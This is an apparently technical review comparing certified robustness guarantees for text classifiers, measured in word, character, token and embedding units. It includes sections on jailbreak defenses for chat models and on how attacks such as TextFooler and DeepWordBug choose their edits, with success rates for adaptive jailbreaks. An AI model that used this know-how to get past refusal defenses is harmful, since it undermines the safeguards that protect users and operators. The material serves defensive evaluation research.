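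The zero describes the worst case. Deletions near the end move fewer words, so they count for much less against the limit. With a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit in 40 slots is 32, and the certificate's condition on shifts allows the deletion of any one of the last 16 words, but not of any earlier word.

Huang and colleagues assume a text without padding, and padding changes the result for short texts. Put the 40-word news item in 256 slots. All the padding is identical, so the blank only has to move to the end of the actual words. The cost of deleting the first word is still 78, but the limit is now 256 instead of 40:

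| Words deleted from the front of the news item | Total shift | Lead needed if the limit is 256 | Lead needed if the limit is 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 31 points | 61 points |
| 2 | 152 | 60 points | impossible |
| 3 | 222 | 87 points | impossible |
| 4 | 288 | impossible | impossible |

There are two limits because Zhang and colleagues set λ to *n* in their theorems for insertions and deletions but to *n*/2 in their experiments. Huang and colleagues used the larger value, *n*. Padding doesn't help the 230-word review under either limit, because deleting its first word produces a position distance of 458, far above both. The conversion to zero therefore holds for long reviews but is too pessimistic for texts of up to 128 words, or 64 with the smaller λ.

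### Are the radii practical?

Zhang and colleagues call their radii "practical", meaning that each corresponds to an amount of change in the words. They published before Huang and colleagues did the conversion and seem not to have answered it in print, but their paper contains the material for a good reply.

The classifiers for insertions and deletions shuffle all the slots. As with reordering, a word's position then has no effect on the copies, so the shifts need no limit. Zhang and colleagues rely on this fact when they prove that the two radii can be combined. Their theorems still limit the shifts, though, and Huang and colleagues took the theorems as stated. The conversion is therefore correct for the published certificate, but the classifier is more robust than that certificate implies.

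The reply largely succeeds for deletions. Without the shifts, only the number of deleted words matters, and here too the published formula is stricter than it needs to be. Its *z* is the largest number of blanked words whose probability is no more than μ′. Blanking every word is nearly always that improbable, so *z* is nearly always *n*. A radius of 1 then requires the winner to have *n* times the runner-up's vote, which is 256 times in the padded news item. A vote of 90% to 10% is only 9 times, so the radius in the first table is 0.

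CERT-ED's condition for missing words gives a better figure, because its proof works just as well when the words are blanked and shuffled. The winner keeps its lead after *d* deletions if *p*^*d* is greater than 1 − μ + μ′. With a 90% to 10% vote, it covers any 1, 2 or 4 deletions at blanking rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. (It applies to texts that fit into the slots. If a text is longer, a deletion brings a new word in at the end.)

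Shuffling doesn't solve the problem for insertions, because the distance between embeddings remains. Huang and colleagues calculate that covering any *r* insertions into a full-length text requires a radius of √*r* times the largest distance between two embeddings in the table. The radii that Zhang and colleagues report are too small to cover even one such insertion. In a short text, the relevant distance is that of the new word's embedding from zero, which may be smaller, but for at least one word it is at least half of that largest distance.

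So "practical" fairly describes the deletion radius and, if the proof can be repaired, the rank radius, but not the insertion radius. Zhang and colleagues object that the radius in CISS exists only in the encoder's space and not in "the practical word space". Their own insertion radius has the same weakness, and Text-CRS, unlike CISS, gives no calculation for converting the distance into a set of texts.

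### Certified accuracy without a stated radius

The main results table in the Text-CRS paper gives certified accuracies for three datasets, two models, four kinds of edit and three noise levels. With the best noise level for each combination of dataset, model and kind of edit, the average is 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary models on unaltered texts. The table doesn't give the radius at which these accuracies hold.

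Certified accuracy in Text-CRS probably counts every correctly labelled text that received a certificate of any size. The published procedure returns a radius whenever the lower bound on the winning label's probability is above one half. The results fit this reading, because certified accuracy for substitutions, insertions and deletions was mostly highest at the weakest noise, where the radii are smallest. Requiring a large radius would have lowered certified accuracy at that noise level.

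Read this way, the 90.2% shows that the noise reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show that the classifiers withstand any particular edit. For that, readers need the paper's separate graphs of certified accuracy against radius, in which every curve eventually drops to zero.

The missing radius also makes the comparison with SAFER hard to interpret. On IMDB with BERT and weak noise, the table lists 89.6% for Text-CRS and 86.4% for SAFER. If SAFER had to certify all listed swaps at once, as in its own paper, while Text-CRS only needed a radius above zero, then SAFER's lower score is for a much larger guarantee.

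### Certificates around texts that an attacker has already altered

Zhang and colleagues also tested Text-CRS against five published attacks. They ran the attacks against ordinary models, kept the altered texts that fooled those models, and gave Text-CRS 500 of these texts per attack. On average, it correctly labelled and certified 88.0% of the texts from TextFooler (which replaces words), 86.9% from the reordering attack, 79.3% and 77.1% from two insertion attacks, and 77.1% from the deletion attack.

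These certificates are centred on the altered texts, so they prove that further small edits to an altered text would not change its label. A certificate would cover the original text only if its radius were at least as large as the distance between the two texts, as it was in CERT-ED's spam example. The table doesn't compare the radii with those distances. The figures do show that altered texts which fool an ordinary model usually don't fool the smoothed one, though an attacker who searched for weaknesses in the smoothed classifier itself might fool it more often.

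Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether the altered texts were still similar in meaning to the originals, and it classified 73% as similar on average. For some of the rest, the original label may no longer be correct, so some of the errors may not be real errors.

The five averages give an overall figure of 81.7%, which Zhang and colleagues present in their introduction as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Most of that gain comes from their decision to give SAFER 0% for the four attacks that do more than swap synonyms, because its certificates don't cover such edits. SAFER's 86.5% against TextFooler therefore becomes an average of 17.3% over the five attacks, about 64 points below Text-CRS. But SAFER can certify a reordered text against further synonym swaps, just as Text-CRS certifies it against further reordering. If a certificate has to cover the changes already made to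 the original text, Text-CRS should have to meet that requirement too. When Zhang and colleagues counted the altered texts that SAFER simply labelled correctly, the gap was 5.5 points.

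## LipsLev and CluCERT: counts of characters and of model tokens

A count of edits has no arbitrary scale, unlike a distance between embeddings, but it still needs a unit. RanMASK and CERT-ED count words, LipsLev counts characters, and some certificates for large language models count tokens, the word pieces a model takes as input.

### One misspelling in three units

Suppose an attacker changes the word "striker" in the 40-word news item. The last column of the table uses an invented tokenizer (the program that cuts a text into tokens). It has single tokens for "striker" and "keeper" but splits "stricker" into "str", "ick" and "er", and "strike r" into "strike" and "r".

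| "striker" becomes | Edits in characters | Edits in words | Edits in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| stricker | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| strike r | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| keeper | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The misspelling "stricker" is one character edit and one word edit, but it turns one model token into three, which takes one token substitution and two insertions. A certificate for token substitutions alone wouldn't cover this misspelling at any radius, because it makes the text two tokens longer.

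A radius of 1 in words covers a change to "stricker", "s7r1k3r" or "keeper", since each is still one word. Adding a space splits the word in two. RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover that change, and Huang and colleagues count it as two edits in CERT-ED.

Such a space can change a real model's prediction. In slides for their paper *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) show a headline about the programming library TensorFlow. BERT classified the headline as science and technology with 99.9% probability. When a space replaced the "n", giving "Te sorFlow", BERT classified it as sports with 99.7% probability.

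Word radii convert into character radii fairly easily. Changing a letter affects at most one word. Adding or removing a space splits one word or joins two, which counts as two word edits. Any *k* character edits therefore amount to at most 2*k* word edits. A CERT-ED radius of 4 words covers any two character edits, or any four if none of them adds or removes a space.

A radius in characters can't be usefully converted to one in words, because replacing a single word can take any number of character edits. Converting a radius in tokens to one in characters requires knowing the most token edits that one character edit can cause. If that number were 3, a radius of 6 tokens would cover two character edits, provided that the certificate allowed insertions and deletions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list calculating this number for tokenizers as an open challenge.

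Tokens are convenient for the defender, who can hide or replace them directly. But two models may split the same text differently, so a radius of 5 tokens can cover different texts for each. Part of a token certificate is also wasted on token sequences that no typed text would produce, since a tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way. Characters suit typing errors and don't depend on a tokenizer or a rule for where words end. Words seem the better choice for comparing methods, since a word radius covers both misspellings and replacements and also gives a character radius.

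### LipsLev: a limit on how fast the scores can change

For LipsLev, Abad Rocamora and colleagues build a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each character edit. They then check, without using random copies, whether the winning label's lead is too large for the edits to erase.

Let *g* be the winning label's score minus the highest rival score. If one edit can change any such lead by at most *G*, then *k* edits can't change the answer as long as

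*g* > *kG*.

*G* is a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. LipsLev measures changes in the input by edit distance in characters. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the training procedure divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the constant for the whole network at or below 1.

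Suppose the classifier scores the news item 3.1 for sports and 0.7 for business, its closest rival, a lead of 2.4. If *G* is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.4, but a third could turn it into a deficit of 0.6, so the certified radius is 2. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the lead to 24, but it would also raise *G* to 10, so the radius would still be 2. The embedding radii in Text-CRS lack this protection against rescaling.

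The method works for convolutional networks, which process a text through a short sliding window. An edit changes the outputs of only the windows that contain it, and the other outputs shift position. If the network then adds up the outputs from all positions, the shift has no effect.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested three versions on AG-News. The versions use different norms, labelled ∞, 1 and 2, to limit changes inside the network:

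| Norm | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Correct after every possible single edit | Certified at radius 1 | Correct after an attack with two edits | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 65.2% | 47.9% | 32.3% | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 54.4% | 34.5% | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |

The third column is exact because it comes from running the classifier on every text one edit away. For the most accurate version, LipsLev certifies 38.8% of texts, while 62.1% are robust. It misses more than a third of the robust texts because the bound assumes that an edit does the most damage possible at each layer. At radius 2, the exhaustive check ran out of time, so the share of robust texts is known only to be between 13.9% and 46.5%.

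The most accurate version of LipsLev takes only 0.0097 seconds per text, though, about 3,000 times less than the exhaustive check. An older certificate based on interval bounds took longer than the exhaustive check and certified only 29.1% of texts at radius 1. LipsLev's guarantee is also deterministic.

### One or two characters, translated into words

A radius of 1 covers "w0rthwhile" and "Te sorFlow". A radius of 2 also covers two words with one wrong character each, or "expend" in place of "spend", the swap that misled BERT in the first section. It doesn't cover "belated" for "late", which takes three edits, or "truly" for "really", which takes four. Deleting "not" and its space also takes four edits, though changing "now" to "not" takes only one. A radius of 1 or 2 therefore protects against one or two typos and a few swaps between words with similar spellings.

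All three versions have a median certified radius of 0, since fewer than half of the texts reach a radius of 1. CERT-ED's median on AG-News was 3 words at a 90% deletion rate. By the conversion above, at least half of the news items are safe from any single character edit, and from any three that leave the spaces unchanged. CERT-ED was also more accurate on unaltered texts, at 91.7% compared with 74.8%. Part of the accuracy gap is because CERT-ED can use RoBERTa, while LipsLev needs a network whose constant it can calculate. But CERT-ED is far slower, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

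LipsLev is difficult to extend to transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's large language models. Transformers relate words to each other through self-attention, which multiplies numbers derived from the input by each other. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow. A finite vocabulary keeps the actual inputs bounded, so some constant exists for them, but it could be far too large to certify even one edit. Some versions of self-attention have a calculable bound, but it grows with the length of the text. LipsLev is the only certificate for language models that Luo and colleagues describe in their survey.

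### CluCERT: similar words in place of blanks

CluCERT certifies classifiers built on large language models. Its developers, a team at the University of Exeter, used ChatGPT-3.5, which they could only query from outside. To classify a text, CluCERT proceeds as follows:

1. Ask a language model which words matter most, keep a fixed number of them and drop the rest.
2. Make 1,000 copies. In each, keep the words at some randomly chosen positions and replace all the others with similar words. The replacements come from WordNet, from neighbours in an embedding space and from specialist word lists.
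3. Turn the copies into embeddings, sort them into clusters and discard all but the largest cluster.
4. Have the language model label the remaining copies, and take the most frequent label.

According to the theorem in *CluCERT*, changing up to *d* words can move a label's share of the vote by at most γΔ. (The formal definition counts tokens, but the replacements and results are in words, so the radius probably is too.) As in RanMASK, Δ is the share of copies that keep at least one changed position. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how often those copies change their label. A text is certified for *d* words if the winner's lead exceeds 2γΔ.

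The proof has to show that the remaining copies are the same for both texts. This holds for blanks, because a blank looks the same whatever word it hides, but the choice of a similar word depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "striker" to "banker", the original's copies contain "striker" or something like "forward" at that position, and the edited text's copies contain "banker" or something like "financier". The two texts may have no copies in common.

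The bound can fail badly, as in the case of an invented classifier that answers "business" whenever it sees "banker" or any of the words that can replace it, and "sports" otherwise. It labels all copies of the original news item sports. If CluCERT replaces 90% of the words in each copy, Δ for one changed word is 10%, so sports should keep at least 90% of the vote after the attack. It gets none, because every copy of the edited text contains "banker" or one of its replacements.

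So noise that draws on similar words doesn't support a claim about any change of *d* words. It could support a narrower claim about swaps from a list, like SAFER's. The broad claim would hold if CluCERT chose each replacement using only the visible words, not the hidden one. The paper describes words predicted from context as an option, and these would satisfy the proof if the prediction met that condition. The experiments used WordNet and embedding neighbours instead.

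Other steps weaken the certificate further:

- The theorem defines γ as a worst case, but the experiments set it equal to the winner's vote share, the same unsound step as RanMASK's β = *p*.
- The radius applies to the shortened text. A single changed word in the full text could alter the ranking of the other words, so that several of the words that CluCERT keeps are different.
- The attacker's edit could also change which cluster is the largest. The theorem on clustering assumes that it moves votes towards the winner on the original text, and doesn't consider the edited text.

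These are the average radii for 2,000 texts from each dataset. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills the blanks, and all four methods worked on shortened texts:

| Method | SST2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

GSM8K is a set of math word problems with numerical answers. An average radius of 1.16 means that many problems have a radius of at least 1. Taken literally, the guarantee means that changing a quantity in one of these problems, say from three apples to five, would leave the model's answer the same. Either the guarantee is false for such edits or the model gets the altered problem wrong. Similar-word noise makes more sense if the intended claim is about rewordings, but the theorem doesn't include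 that restriction.

CluCERT may still be a useful defence despite the doubts about its certificate. In tests with the language model Vicuna on AG-News, two published attacks succeeded 29.8% and 26.9% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 47.1% and 42.6% against RanMASK. CluCERT also produced its copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

### Certificates for prompts to chat models

Some recent certificates are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. The two labels are then refusal and compliance, and the certificate should guarantee that a refusal stays a refusal.

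In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into structural tokens, such as the system prompt and the chat template, and "semantic" tokens, which make up the user's request. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, always shows the structural tokens and hides a random selection of the semantic ones. The radius counts changes among the semantic tokens only. A radius of 8 would mean a user could replace any eight tokens of the request without changing the decision, if the template stays the same. They describe an attacker who can also insert and delete tokens, but their distance compares texts position by position, so it covers only substitutions.

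The published radii are far too large. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide all the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winner's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ, which is correct. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, the printed condition certifies one change for a vote of 75% to 25%. But the 70% of copies that show the changed token could all switch, leaving the winner with 5%. The correct condition would require a lead above 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

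In the next table, the limits assume a unanimous vote and a very long prompt, and they are lower or equal for shorter ones. The limit for the printed condition also allows for the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues used:

| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Limit under the printed condition | Limit under the correct condition | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
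| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend showing 70% of the tokens, which leaves accuracy almost unaffected on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge used here to check how much hiding tokens harms ordinary answers. No certificate is possible at that setting. The median of 8 and average radii of 14.3 to 15.2 that they report there are too high even for the printed condition, so the formula alone can't explain them. A radius of a few tokens is possible if the copies show only 10% of the request, but accuracy on MMLU then falls to 34.2%.

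Other guarantees for prompts include a number that can be mistaken for a radius. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak fails once at least *k* of its characters change. The defender makes these changes, so *k* measures how fragile the attack is and doesn't limit what the attacker may write. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the success of real jailbreaks declines exponentially as more characters change, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. It therefore assumes only that the jailbreak fails with probability at least 1 − ε after *k* changes. The guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that violates this weaker assumption, even if the prompt differs only slightly from a harmless one.

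Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, dispense with a count of edits altogether. Their defence damages each copy of the prompt, repairs it by a method such as spell-checking or paraphrasing, and takes a vote over the model's responses. If the model refuses a single processed copy with probability α, the vote over *N* copies results in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

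α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*).

For ten copies and a 95% chance of refusal, the formula requires α to be at least 88.7%. An exact calculation shows that about 70% is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. With two copies, their faster setting, the formula requires an α above 100%, so it cannot guarantee a 95% chance of refusal. An exact calculation requires only about 78%.

This guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. Measuring α for one jailbreak shows how reliably the vote will stop it, but a prompt that differs by a single word may have a completely different α. Lin and colleagues try to go further by assuming that α rises by at least a fixed amount as the defence alters more of the prompt. They call this amount a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant, as in LipsLev, limits how much a function can change and can't guarantee a rise. When they tested an adaptive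 attack against the strongest version of their defence, it succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna and 16% of requests to GPT-3.5. For most of the prompts that succeeded, α was probably below one half.

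## Comparing the guarantees by which texts they cover

Two certificates that use different units can still be compared without converting them, because each covers a definite set of texts. If one set contains the other, the wider guarantee implies the narrower one. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proposed this test for image classifiers. Under it, one certificate is superior to another only if the two classifiers give the input the same label and the first certificate's set contains all of the second's and more.

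### When one guarantee implies another

Replacing the words that differ turns one text into another of equal length, so the edit distance between them can't exceed the Hamming distance. An edit radius of 5 therefore implies a substitution radius of 5. The converse is false, even for texts of equal length, because one deletion and one insertion can together change the words at all 40 positions of the news item.

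Synonym guarantees are harder to place. Suppose the 40-word news item reads:

> A late winner from the visiting striker helped the team beat their old rivals on Saturday and climb to second in the table. The home manager blamed poor defending and a string of injuries for another disappointing result.

Suppose also that one certificate covers every combination of listed synonyms, as SAFER's does, and another covers any six substitutions, as RanMASK's can. Only the synonym certificate covers this version, which makes seven listed swaps:

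> A late winner from the visiting forward helped the side defeat their old rivals on Saturday and rise to second place in the table, while the home coach blamed weak defending and a string of injuries for another discouraging result.

Only the six-word certificate covers the next version, which changes a single word, because "belated" is not on the list for "late":

> A belated winner from the visiting striker helped the team beat their old rivals on Saturday and climb to second place in the table, while the home manager blamed poor defending and a string of injuries for another disappointing result.

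Both certificates cover the item with "forward" as the only change, so the two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. A text in which few words have listed synonyms is an exception. If only six words of the item had them, the six-word guarantee would cover every combination of those synonyms.

| A guarantee against | implies a guarantee against | but not against |
|---|---|---|
| any *r* word edits | any *r* substitutions; any *r* listed swaps; any *r*/2 character edits, rounded down | more than *r* listed swaps |
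| any *r* word substitutions | any *r* listed swaps | one inserted or deleted word |
| any number of listed swaps | any *r* listed swaps, for every *r* | one unlisted word |
| *r* character edits | *r* misspelt words with one wrong letter each | replacing one word with any other |

The table assumes that all the guarantees use the same lists and the same rule for where words end.

The table omits embedding distances because a radius in embedding space can't be converted into word edits without measuring how far apart the words are. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measures this for a toy classifier certified to a radius of 0.0001. That radius is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter dropped, so the certificate may cover hardly any text except the original. The paper offers the comparison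 as a guide to scale, not as a certificate against edited tokens.

When neither set contains the other, we can still compare them by looking for inputs that only one covers. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) does this for image certificates of different shapes, searching for changes that its own method certifies but that lie outside the radius from randomized smoothing. The two altered news items above are text examples of such inputs.

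### From the volume of a region to a number of texts

Eiras and colleagues also wanted a number for the size of a certified set, and they used volume because their sets were ellipsoids, which have no single radius. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, did the same for a classifier unaffected by changes in some directions. Its certified region extends without limit in those directions, so they measured only the part inside the cube of possible pixel values.

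Their median volume on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of the ANCER method. A ball would gain that much volume if its radius became only 1.7 times as large, because each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 10⁹²⁵. Eiras and colleagues avoid such figures by taking the *n*th root of the volume, where *n* is the number of dimensions, which gives something like a radius.

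Texts are discrete, so their counterpart to volume is a count. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues define the certified cardinality as the number of different texts in the certified set and report its base-10 logarithm. For a text of *n* words, a substitution radius *r* and a vocabulary of *V* words, the count is

Σ C(*n*, *i*)(*V* − 1)^*i*, summed over *i* from 0 to *r*.

C(*n*, *i*) counts the ways to choose which *i* of the *n* words change, and each changed word can become any of the *V* − 1 other words in the vocabulary. With *n* = 38, *r* = 2 and *V* = 50,265, there are 703 pairs of positions and 50,264² ways to fill each pair. Adding the texts with one change or none gives about 1.78 × 10¹², whose base-10 logarithm is 12.25. This matches the published median for RanMASK on AG-News at 80% masking.

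Texts within a given edit distance are harder to count, because different sequences of edits can lead to the same text. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound, the count for a text that repeats one word throughout, which has the fewest neighbours of any text of its length. For 38 words and two edits, almost all of these neighbours contain two new words. There are 703 ways to place them if both replace existing words (giving a text of 38 words), 741 if one replaces a word and the other is inserted (39 words), and 780 if both are inserted (40 words). The total is about 5.6 × 10¹², with a base-10 logarithm of 12.75. The exact count for an ordinary text is at most about ten times the bound.

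### CERT-ED and RanMASK by count

The table gives median radii and the median logarithm of the count, from the experiments in *CERT-ED*:

| Texts | Share of words hidden or deleted | RanMASK radius | RanMASK log count | CERT-ED radius | CERT-ED log count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 2 | 12.25 | 2 | 12.65 |
| AG-News | 90% | 4 | 22.91 | 3 | 18.65 |
| SatNews | 90% | 4 | 27.84 | 5 | 35.08 |
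| SatNews | 95% | 7 | 47.09 | 8 | 54.76 |

In the first row, where both radii are 2, CERT-ED covers about 2.5 times as many texts. The ratio would be just over 3 for a single 38-word text, but the two medians come from texts of different lengths, and CERT-ED's 12.65 is the bound for a 34-word text.

For SatNews, Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED certifies sets of texts up to 10¹⁰ times larger than RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. In a 385-word article, allowing eight substitutions instead of seven multiplies the number of texts covered by about 2.4 million, so a factor of 10¹⁰ corresponds to between one and two extra edits. That is a real advantage, and CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions, but the number of extra edits describes the gain better than the ratio of set sizes does.

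In the second row, RanMASK's certificate covers about 18,000 times as many texts as CERT-ED's, but only CERT-ED's covers an inserted word. By the lower bound, covering insertions and deletions as well as substitutions multiplies the count by only a little more than *r* + 1, or roughly 4 for a radius of 3, while allowing one more substitution multiplies it by several hundred thousand. A method that covers one extra substitution but no insertions will therefore have a higher count than one that covers every kind of edit, even if the exact edit count is ten times the bound.

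Certificates against deletions cover the fewest texts for their radius. In the earlier example, CERT-ED's certificate allowed for 21 missing words, more than half of the 40-word news item. Removing up to 21 words can produce at most about 7.5 × 10¹¹ different texts, fewer than the 2 × 10¹² that two arbitrary substitutions can produce.

### Testing the count on synonym lists

We should also be able to compare the two overlapping certificates for the news item by counting the texts each covers. If each of the 40 words has eight listed synonyms, there are nine options at each position, so the synonym certificate covers 9⁴⁰ texts, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸. The six-word certificate covers about 6 × 10³⁴. The synonym set is about 2,400 times larger, but it excludes any text with even one misspelt word.

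The two sets share about 10¹² texts, which are those with at most six listed swaps. This is a tiny fraction of either set, so each certificate mostly covers texts that the other doesn't.

The ranking also depends on two assumptions that have nothing to do with the classifier:

| Assumption | Texts covered by synonym certificate | Texts covered by six-word certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words with synonyms, vocabulary of 50,265 | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10³⁴ |
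| 40 words with synonyms, vocabulary of 200,000 | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |
| 20 words with synonyms, vocabulary of 50,265 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

The third row is closer to real English, because words such as "the", "of" and "Saturday" have few if any synonyms. In that row, the synonym certificate covers more texts than a certificate for three arbitrary substitutions, but fewer than one for four.

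The vocabulary of 50,265 entries comes from RoBERTa and consists mostly of word pieces, but the proofs for CERT-ED and RanMASK also cover "s7r1k3r" and any other string without spaces. Because these strings can be any length, the proofs cover infinitely many texts. The assumed vocabulary *V* corresponds to the cube of pixel values in the image work, except that *V* is chosen, while the image format determines the range of a pixel. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary is one of the assumptions about the attacker.

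Most of the counted texts are also nonsense. Suppose that, at each position in the news item, 100 of the 50,264 possible replacements would leave a readable sentence. If six words change, all six replacements are readable in only about one text in 16 million billion. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a study of how closely language models reproduce their training texts. They calculate that a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² versions within two substitutions, and note that many, such as one with "jazz" in place of "the", have almost no chance of being generated.

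One existing approach adds up the probabilities that a language model gives to the nearby texts, instead of counting them all equally. A certificate could be measured in the same way, but the result might be worse for security, because attackers use words like "w0rthwhile", which a language model gives a very low probability. A weighted count would reflect ordinary rewording more and attacks less.

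### What the count is good for

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues defend the logarithm of the count as a "balanced summary metric". They argue that plotting accuracy against radius disadvantages edit-distance methods, because RanMASK gets the same credit for a radius of 3 that covers only substitutions. They are right, and the count moves the comparison in the right direction, since it always ranks the edit certificate higher at equal radius and length.

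Counting the texts each certificate covers can also show that one certificate doesn't imply another. If a synonym certificate covers 10³⁸ texts and a six-word certificate covers 10³⁵, the six-word certificate can't imply the synonym certificate, because a set can't contain a larger one. But a certificate that covers more texts doesn't necessarily imply one that covers fewer, as the news item shows.

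Within a single method, the count adds little information to the radius. On AG-News, where text lengths vary only moderately, ranking texts by count amounts to ranking them by radius and then by length. The count can still distinguish results with the same median radius. RanMASK's median radius is 4 at both 90% and 95% masking, but its median log count rises from 22.91, for a text of 25 words, to 23.67, for a text of 38 words. So at 90% masking the median falls among the shorter texts with a radius of 4, and nearly half of all texts have a smaller radius. The certified accuracy at radius 4 would show this more directly.

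Counting covered texts also favors longer texts. At a radius of 2, the 230-word film review has 34 times as many covered texts as the news item, only because it has more pairs of words to choose from. An attacker who needs to change three words would not find that any harder in the review than in the news item.

The count seems useful as a secondary figure for methods whose sets have similar shapes, provided *V* is stated. It is a poor basis for ranking a synonym certificate against a word certificate, or for judging the value of protection against insertions and deletions.

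### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing two certificates starts with the edits each one permits. They can be compared on any claim that both imply, even if each also covers other texts. For SAFER and RanMASK, that claim could be that no six listed swaps change the answer. SAFER's theorem already allows a cap on the number of swaps, and a RanMASK radius of 6 covers every text those swaps can produce. The methods could then be compared directly by the share of texts for which each proves the claim. For CERT-ED and RanMASK, the common claim is about substitutions, and their radii can be compared directly. If an article has an edit radius of 5 under CERT-ED and a substitution radius of 4 under RanMASK, CERT-ED gives the wider guarantee, and seeing this doesn't require counting the texts covered. If the radii are 3 and 4, neither guarantee implies the other, and a table should list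 insertions and deletions separately.

Both methods should process the same test texts, split into words by the same rule, and start from the same base model where possible. Huang and colleagues did this when they reran RanMASK. They also used the same noise rates for both methods, but equal noise does not mean equal accuracy. On SatNews, CERT-ED classified 92.07% of unaltered articles correctly with 95% of the words deleted, and RanMASK classified 92.09% correctly with 90% hidden. At these settings, the median radius is 8 for CERT-ED and 4 for RanMASK, compared with 8 and 7 at equal noise. The comparison at similar accuracy is the relevant one for someone who can accept only a certain loss of accuracy.

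Which method ranks higher can also depend on the summary statistic. On IMDB, AdaptDel+ has a larger mean radius than CERT-ED at 90% deletion but a smaller median log count (14.01 compared with 14.49). Reporting certified accuracy at each radius avoids having to choose between the two statistics.

The effect of the confidence level on the certified radius depends on how many copies are sampled. Suppose a sentiment classifier with two labels uses CERT-ED's 90% deletion rate, and all 100 copies of a film review receive the same label. The certified radius is 6 at 95% confidence and 5 at 99.9%. With 1,000 unanimous copies, it is 6 at both levels. A comparison therefore has to fix the confidence and either the number of copies or the computing time. Fixing the computing time would favor CERT-ED, which is faster than RanMASK.

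The confidence also has to refer to the same kind of guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared their proxy certificates with ordinary randomized smoothing on ImageNet photographs. Smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, using 2,000 runs of the model for each. With the proxy as a first filter, the combined method approved 72.35%, using an average of 829 runs. The difference of 2.29 percentage points equals the reported share of images that the proxy approved and smoothing could not certify, so the higher total does not show that more images have smoothing's guarantee.

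## How many words published attacks change

Papers that present attacks on text classifiers usually report how many words the attack changes before the label flips, so we can check whether a certified radius of 2 or 4 words would cover a typical attack. Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED against five attacks that date from 2018 to 2020. These attacks targeted BERT and older networks, so the figures are a historical benchmark, not a measure of current attacks.

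### How the attacks choose their edits

All five attacks work by trial and error. They submit altered texts to the network and record the score it gives the correct label, without access to its internals. Most first rank the words by how much that score depends on each one, then alter the highest-ranked words until the predicted label changes.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the important words. It can turn "Team" into "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats these misspellings as unknown words, though a person can still read them.

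TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms. To rank words by importance, it deletes each one in turn. For an important word, it considers up to 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. It drops those that have a different part of speech or make the text too dissimilar according to a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into one embedding. If a remaining candidate changes the predicted label, TextFooler uses it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

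The other three attacks get their candidates from a language model, so the candidates depend on the sentence:

- BERT-Attack replaces words with BERT's suggestions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the original word in place while BERT makes them. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog".
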